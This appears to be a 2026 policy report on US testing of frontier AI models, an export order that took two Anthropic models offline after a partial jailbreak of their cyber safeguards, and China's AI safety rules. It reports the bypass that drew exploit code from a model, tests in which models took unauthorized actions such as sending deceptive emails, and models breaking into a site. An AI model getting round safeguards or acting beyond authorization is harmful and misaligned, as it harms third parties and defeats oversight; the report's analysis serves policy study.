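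The US government can't make a Chinese developer wait for test results before releasing a model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). US and British tests between those dates did not delay the release. Including open models in the framework would immediately affect American developers such as Meta, but it would affect Chinese developers only if they agreed to take part or had something to lose in the US market.

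### What export controls can do about published weights

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only "at the right chokepoints". The first half is hard to dispute. Even if BIS ended the exemption for published software, this would achieve little for models already in circulation. A version of GLM-5.3 that fits into 217 gigabytes takes about half an hour to download over a fast connection:

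217 gigabytes × 8 = 1,736 gigabits

1,736 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,736 seconds, or 29 minutes

Once a model has been released for download, anyone can pass on a copy without asking the developer. An export license requirement depends on exporters applying for licenses, and such a model may have thousands of exporters in dozens of countries.

The second half of Khawam's argument is more useful, but each point at which the government could act has drawbacks. It could act earliest on the supply of chips and rented computing power, which a developer needs before it has any weights to publish. Controls on these can delay a Chinese model, but they affect harmless models as much as dangerous ones. The government can also try to keep Chinese developers from querying US models on a large scale, although Zhipu apparently did so despite being on the Entity List.

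For American models, officials could act just before publication, while the weights are still private. BIS repealed its special controls on closed weights in November 2026, but it could still try to use an is-informed letter. This would come close to the licensing of new models that Trump's order disclaims, and it might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. It is unclear whether this protection extends to weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument or an explanation.

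After a developer publishes a model, the government could still put pressure on the companies that distribute it or run it for others. MacCarthy notes that most people would get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or use it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for abandoning ineffective export controls, also argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act, since they can watch for misuse and close accounts.

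A ban on hosting would be a domestic rule, not an export control, and would mainly affect law-abiding businesses. A skilled criminal group could still download the model from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, and rent two H200s outside the United States. This is a serious weakness because the cyber tests are mainly about attackers. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign facilities and sees cooperation with China as the solution.

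An essay in Just Security takes a similar view of export controls in general, arguing that they can gain time and protect particular military technologies but no longer determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere can build on open models. That time is still useful if defenders use it to repair their software before a comparable open model appears. Export controls and early access for defenders would then support each other, but only if the government knew roughly how many months it had.

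### Whether testing loses customers or wins them

The argument that testing helps China depends on how long testing delays US models. Chinese models trail US models by seven months on average. If testing delayed every US model by a full 30 days, the gap would shrink to about six months and stay there, because the delays would not add up from one model to the next. The effect may be even smaller, because developers already test their own models before release and the government can do some of its work at the same time. Chinese developers that distill US models would also have to wait longer for each new one.

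The calculation changes if the review has no reliable end, or if it restricts the developer's own engineers, because delays would then accumulate. The order allows up to 30 days of access but doesn't stop officials from making further requests afterwards. Given what happened in June, a company might wait until officials are satisfied. The 90-day review in the draft would take up over 40 percent of the seven months.

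Opponents of restrictions can point to two releases that followed the June order against Anthropic. Lawfare reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders that any business could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Preparing a model takes far longer than a day or two, so neither release can have been a response to the order. Still, American developers have to compete with what Zhipu advertised. A foreign company may accept that US officials tested its supplier's model for a month, but not the risk that they might switch it off later.

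The opposing claim is that buyers and allies will trust tested models more. The best evidence for it comes from open-source developers who fear losing customers to "government-approved" competitors. If they are right, testing gives the largest American companies an advantage rather than driving their customers to China. But their fear is only a prediction of lost sales. Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models mainly for price and performance, and a US test of a more expensive model would not have changed their choice for summarizing phone calls. Testing might matter more to a bank choosing a model to look for flaws in its own systems.

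Secrecy weakens the case for trust, because a bank can't rely on a result it never sees. Allied governments are in a similar position, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government will count as a trusted partner. For now, those governments may learn more from Britain's AI Security Institute, which published unflattering results about two US models in the summer. During its cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see the same behavior. Unlike with the American reviews, customers can read about the test and its conditions.

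The US government could gain some of this trust with little effort by publishing a short summary of each review after the model comes out. Officials could state which version they tested, for how long, what kinds of risk they looked for and whether the developer fixed the problems they found, without revealing the benchmark. Smaller developers would also need a way to submit their models, or the summaries would become the mark of approval they worry about.

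## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump ordered a voluntary testing system, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models without a license. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public had no access for 18 days. US officials had long used export controls to keep chips from foreign buyers, but they had never used them to restrict who could use a running AI model.

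### Release and recall

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation rested on two laws. A judge struck down the designation under one law in August, and an appeals court upheld it under the other in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic continued to work with CAISI and other agencies on testing.

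On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who gets slightly past them should receive only an answer that was probably harmless anyway.

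Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. Officials had no formal power to approve it, so any approval must have been informal.

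Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a partial way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this when he testified in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

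On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a private "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular foreign companies. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

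Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models, but gave no evidence that any had tried. According to the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would have to apply for an "individually-validated license". Such licensing suits a company that ships a few machines to a known buyer, but not one with hundreds of millions of users.

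Anthropic had no quick way to distinguish foreigners from Americans. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so it can't distinguish a Canadian engineer in Seattle from an American colleague. Many requests also come through business customers' software, which may serve employees in several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies might have to control this indirect access as well. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

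### What each side said about the bypass

A senior administration official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously and had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

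Anthropic's side denied nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that they never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It objected that recalling every developer's models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

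Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same flaws and says Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found them. It says every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that had alarmed officials. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this ability from a foreign attacker, who could download Kimi from its Chinese developer.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but they don't rule out that the same technique could have drawn something worse out of Fable 5, a much stronger model than Kimi. Officials had reason to worry about that, but they didn't publish an example. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading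 because GPT-5.5 could do the same things. Anthropic's account of the bypass's severity is therefore more convincing, but outsiders can't tell which side is right about the phone calls.

An administration official gave a different reason for the order on the day it was issued. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). This would be a reasonable aim, but it would mean that Anthropic could not have ended the ban just by repairing Fable 5.

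Some people suspected the order was retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back its new models too, so hostility to Anthropic probably doesn't fully explain the order.

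### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to share Mythos 5 with its own foreign staff, or with a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

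The government first released Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, and kept Fable 5 off the market. Officials knew who would use Mythos 5 and were relying on the choice of users rather than on filters.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on the same day, in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released it to about 20 organizations that officials had approved. The request came after the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no license requirement applied to GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was still offline at the time.

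The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 percent. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. Assuming each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is:

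at 99 percent: 1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent

at 99.9 percent: 1 − 0.999^100 = 10 percent

Anthropic's monitoring might catch the attacker long before the hundredth attempt. The company also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help with an attack. But no model has perfect safeguards, so a government that allows any model online has to decide how many failures to accept. The Commerce Department published no such figure. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which made Fable 5 less useful to defenders.

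Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI published no report on Fable 5. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's testing body thought highly of safeguards that the department had found inadequate on June 12, though it may have reached this view only during the two weeks of talks. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job.

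### What Anthropic promised

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his June 26 letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Four days later, Anthropic published more specific commitments. It promised to give selected government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help the testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. For joint research, it will set up teams and provide computing power. It will also work with competitors on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

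Some of these commitments continued what Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years. The most useful addition may be the access to safeguards, because the dispute was about whether users could get around Fable 5's filters, not what the underlying model could do. The commitments include no minimum testing period and no rule for what happens if the testers find a problem.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

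Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Developers would score each finding on four criteria. The last column of the table is a rough attempt to apply them to Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
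| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Low according to Anthropic, high according to officials |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | Unclear |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online | Low at first, higher after the publicity |

With a scale like this, the two sides could have argued about something more precise than whether Fable 5 was a "cyber weapon". It wouldn't have settled the dispute, because they disagreed about breadth and the proposal doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. Adding them up would be misleading, because a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is. Capability gain probably has to count for more than the other three.

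That criterion compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, so the same bypass scores lower each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, some jailbreaks of Fable 5 became less serious by this measure although Fable 5 had not changed. The criterion is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers would use another. But it would be a poor measure of the total danger, which could grow even as every individual score falls.

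The companies writing the scale would also be judged by it. A developer has reason to score jailbreaks of its own models low, and perhaps those of its competitors high. Testers such as CAISI or the UK institute could score jailbreaks instead, but the proposal leaves that open.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use in countries such as China and Russia.

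Each provision fits only part of the order. The rule on military intelligence allows a quick private letter, but it covers only particular countries, and Lutnick restricted users from every country. The provision on emerging technology isn't limited to particular countries. But the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a letter from two Democratic and two Republican members of the House, cites the interagency review and public notice that the law requires under that provision. Kessler said an is-informed letter required no interagency review. By combining the provisions, the department was able to act quickly and restrict users from every country.

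The best argument for such a broad order is that Chinese and Russian users could easily evade a ban that applied only to them. Chinese developers had reportedly used thousands of accounts under false identities to question Claude. But the risk of evasion supports stricter checks on who is behind an account. It is a weak reason to exclude a French hospital's security team, and an even weaker one to exclude Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

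The order also assumes that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. In Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a law professor at the University of Minnesota distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

| What is controlled | Does the user receive it? | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | The rule would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but not ordinary customers |
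| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Yes | Lutnick restricted the models, not particular kinds of answers |
| Any use of the running model | The user receives only answers | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The legal question for a foreigner in the United States is whether Anthropic "releases" technology or source code by answering a prompt. Under a 2016 BIS rule, a release has to reveal the technology itself, and "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving users access to Fable 5 is therefore not a release, because they never see its weights, architecture or source code. Calling the model itself "technology" is also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the regulations define technology as information required to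 develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't name that item.

Earlier opinions on cloud services from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also favor Anthropic. In 2009 BIS found that renting out computing power was not an export and that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. Anthropic had been running its business on much the same assumption. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS went further, finding that no software is exported when a foreigner uses a finished program on an American server.

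The government can point to a caveat in the 2014 opinion that there "may be export of technology" in such a case. A server that sends back the design of a controlled weapon has presumably exported the design, even if the program stays where it is. This supports Rozenshtein's middle category, control over particular answers. The 2009 opinion also said that a service that isn't an export can still need a license if the provider knows it will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. But that rule depends on what the provider knows about a customer, so it couldn't justify a ban on everyone.

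The government can also point to distillation. If a Chinese developer can train its own model on Claude's answers, access to Claude may gradually transfer its abilities even though the developer never gets the weights. Anthropic has publicly warned about this risk, so it would find it awkward to deny.

The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer translates into object code it can run. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source. Yet the regulations treat giving source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export and expressly exclude object code. If such laborious reconstruction doesn't count for software, it is hard to see why it should count for a model.

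The analogy is strong, and Anthropic's case is in one respect stronger, because someone who receives object code has the whole working program, while a user of Fable 5 has only some answers. The government could reply that distillation is already happening on a large scale, but that would support limiting how many questions each customer may ask and would hardly justify a complete ban.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published material. The Harvard essay calls this a "plausible out" because Fable 5 was available to the public. This seems doubtful, since the exception protects software that people can pass on freely, and Anthropic let customers use Fable 5 but not copy it. The exception would have fitted much better if Anthropic had published the weights, which is a strange result because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

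The choice of law also explains why the order singled out foreigners. Christakis argues that officials wanted the models offline for everybody but had no power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The strongest tool they could use immediately was export controls, which apply to foreigners. Christakis therefore thinks Europeans were wrong to see the order as aimed at them, but still criticizes it because an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 when a French defender could not.

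### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the court to cancel the order (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions.

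Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on its claims. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the same threat remained for "every company building on American AI", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She was speaking for her client, but the point is fair, because an order that officials lift after 18 days can do a lot of damage before a judge has time to decide whether it was legal. The developer may also prefer to negotiate. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, and investors would not have welcomed a long fight over whether it could sell its best product.

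The House members had sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence, the standard he had applied and who would decide when the models could return. Congress could answer the main legal question, whether BIS has the power to control remote use, by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown reads the bill's existence as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have that power.

### What the order did to testing

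The Commerce Department's letter pressured other developers to take part in Trump's voluntary testing system. Kessler linked the letter to the testing system in July, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in Trump's order. A developer can still decline to have its model tested, but it has to consider that BIS might restrict the model.

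This probably made developers cooperate more. Anthropic promised earlier access and more staff, and OpenAI limited its release when asked. Supporters of compulsory testing can argue that a voluntary system works only as long as companies find it convenient, and that a government needs some way to act when a dangerous flaw is discovered after release. Amodei had written a few days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

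Anthropic had already followed the voluntary system. The government had tested Fable 5 and, if the company's account is right, approved its release. A developer would conclude from this case that good relations with officials offer more protection than good test results. Published criteria would have changed that. If BIS had said in advance what kind of jailbreak would lead to a recall, Anthropic could have tested for it, and the public could have judged whether Fable 5 met the standard.

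The case may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Safety testing depends on outsiders who look for weaknesses and tell the developer. Amazon's finding took its own partner's best product off the market for 18 days, so another company might hesitate to raise a similar problem with officials, although a competitor might be glad to. Anthropic has since started a program for researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks directly, which should help with findings that don't need the government's attention.

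A less drastic remedy would have reduced these problems. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating the security of frontier models nor remedies proportionate to the findings. Anthropic already sends requests that its new classifier blocks to the weaker Opus 4.8. Officials could have asked it to send all programming requests there too for a few weeks. That would have inconvenienced many customers and might have missed some disguised requests, but lawyers and biologists could have kept using Fable 5.

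BIS could also write a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to describe the abilities that concern the bureau. So far BIS has not done this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced its November rule on remote access, which covers rented chips, not the use of models. By early December no similar letter to another AI developer had become public. Such letters are confidential, so there may have been one, but a shutdown on the scale of Fable 5 would be impossible to hide.

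Some members of Congress want a clearer power to switch models off. Ted Lieu, one of the four who had questioned Lutnick's order, called for a "kill switch" in August after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). A legislator can believe that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model and still object to it using a private letter, without a stated standard, to do so.

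### Reactions abroad

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it would probably happen again.

The outage lasted 18 days, or 4.9 percent of a year, while a cloud service that promises 99.9 percent availability can be down for less than nine hours a year. Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers still had a service, but of lower quality. A company that had rebuilt its product around Fable 5, as Legion had, could not necessarily switch back overnight.

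In France, politicians on both the far right and the left saw the shutdown as a reason to rely less on US technology. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for Mistral, the leading French AI developer, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A spokesperson for the European Commission said the case further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. The EU had already launched a program for this in early June, before the order, and the shutdown gave the program's supporters a vivid example.

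India sought a promise from Washington, and on June 25 its government said the United States had assured it that it would not abruptly lose access to AI, according to *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). That assurance has some value, but Trump's order had also disclaimed licensing ten days before Anthropic received its letter. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that others in India proposed spending 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year on domestic AI and using more open-source and Chinese models.

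Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group, argued instead that India should concentrate on building applications, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. That would be much cheaper than training frontier models, but an application built on an American model can lose access to it, as Legion did. Using an open-weight model would remove this particular risk and cost less than building a national champion, though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

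Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expected Chinese open models to become an "attractive back-up" for some uses. He also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider. This suggests that foreign customers will add Chinese models as a back-up rather than abandon American ones. In October the Congressional Research Service noted reports that the shutdown had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology, though changes in use are harder to measure than plans and speeches.

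No published figures clearly show that the order caused customers to move to Chinese or domestic models. DeepSeek's share of use on the marketplace OpenRouter doubled between January and June, but most of those months came before the order. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarizes a CNBC report that companies such as Coinbase and Shopify had adopted Chinese models mainly to cut costs. Both are North American companies with plenty of other suppliers, so their choices are weak evidence of how a bank in Mumbai or Frankfurt reacted. Comparing foreign and American customers after June 12 would be more informative, because both groups lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days but the foreign customers had more reason to fear being the only ones cut off next time.

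## China's safety rules and its own export controls

American companies submit their models to the US government voluntarily, but since August 2023 developers in China have had to test a chatbot and file it with the authorities before offering it to the public. Beijing has also tightened restrictions on what leaves the country, first on rare earths, then on start-ups and researchers. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI models.

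### What a chatbot must pass in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates and censors the country's internet. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to assess any public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people, and to file it with the agency. In practice, this requirement covers every general chatbot.

The developer first tests its service against a national standard. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there try the service themselves, and the CAC in Beijing then reviews the case. A company that only connects its app to a model already on file goes through a shorter registration. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the full procedure.

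The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, sex, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
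| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, health | 20 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong medical information | 20 |

The developer checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be acceptable. It then writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Two more sets of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent in the other.

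The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Developers therefore have to teach their models answers that officials will accept, because a model that refuses every political question would fail. This may help explain why Chinese models sometimes repeat official narratives instead of refusing.

The pass rates suit common and fairly mild harms. Suppose a developer uses all 2,000 questions and the model gives an unacceptable answer to all 20 about one risk. That costs it only one percentage point:

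20 ÷ 2,000 = 1 percent

Even one useful answer to someone seeking help with a biological weapon could be too many. Under a 2024 document on which the standard is based, developers were supposed to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make such weapons, but the document included no test for any of these.

Since September 2025, services must also label text, images, sound and video made with AI. One label must be visible or audible to users, and another in the file's metadata must identify the provider. On an image 1,000 pixels high and wide, the lettering must be at least 50 pixels tall. Social media platforms must check the metadata and warn users about AI-generated content. Anyone can remove both labels by editing the file, so the system is better at preventing careless mistakes than deliberate fraud.

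Almost none of these rules apply to weights published for users abroad. The 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exclude products that the public there can't use, as well as research. A developer that only posts weights on Hugging Face doesn't have to file them. But most large developers also run a chatbot in China, so foreigners who download the model get any training it received to pass the Chinese test. They don't get the keyword filters or the labels, which the developer adds on its own servers.

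In its Nature paper, DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate when the weights are used alone, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as considerably better when they are combined with DeepSeek's filtering system.

### Work on severe risks

Experts working under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It covers dangers that the filing test leaves out, including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It also warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it. The framework recommends grading each system by its use, ability and scale, and making sure people can stop it, but it is only advisory and carries no penalties.

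The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, includes an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article gives regulators a firmer legal basis for new safety rules, but the law doesn't describe a test for dangerous abilities.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, voluntarily agreed through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests and disclose more about their safety work. Zhipu had already signed an international safety pledge that year. Outsiders have had little published evidence to check whether the 17 companies have kept their commitments.

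The most detailed Chinese work on severe risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that specializes in AI safety. In July 2025 they published a framework under which developers should strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a "yellow line" and stop if it crosses a "red line". The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

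None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biology and chemistry. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is out of date, since Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself a year later. Since November 2025, Concordia AI has also run a platform that compares the risks of 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers.

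These tests show that Chinese researchers can do safety testing, but Chinese developers have published much less about testing their own models. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, compared seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial tests for dangers such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, each received an F overall.

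Meta and xAI had not reported such tests either, and each got a D, so the difference is partly between three leading companies and everyone else. The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing can score as badly as one that doesn't test. Chinese companies may see less need to publish voluntary policies when they already send test results to a regulator, though those tests cover other risks.

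Disclosure has improved since. Zhipu publicly warned about GLM-5.3's hacking abilities and delayed releasing the weights to strengthen the safeguards, although the filing rules did not require it to. Still, no outside body had to confirm that the safeguards were good enough before Zhipu could publish the weights.

### Rare earths, Manus and researchers' travel

China has more leverage over materials than over AI models. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. On October 9, 2025, the commerce ministry announced new controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the US rule of September 29 on subsidiaries of companies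 on US restriction lists.

The controls resembled American ones. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes them as the ministry's first use of its export controls on trade between other countries. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, they covered foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths or made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The threshold was 0.1 percent of the product's value, so a $10 million machine with $10,000 worth of Chinese rare earths would have needed a Chinese license. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

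After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls until November 10, 2026, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. By threatening to restrict rare earth exports, Beijing had won a concession that it had not won through years of protests about chip controls. China's April 2025 controls on seven rare earths remained in force.

China kept using its other export controls during the truce. In June 2026 the ministry barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) items to ten US organizations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Two days later the ministry expanded the system for reporting violations involving strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

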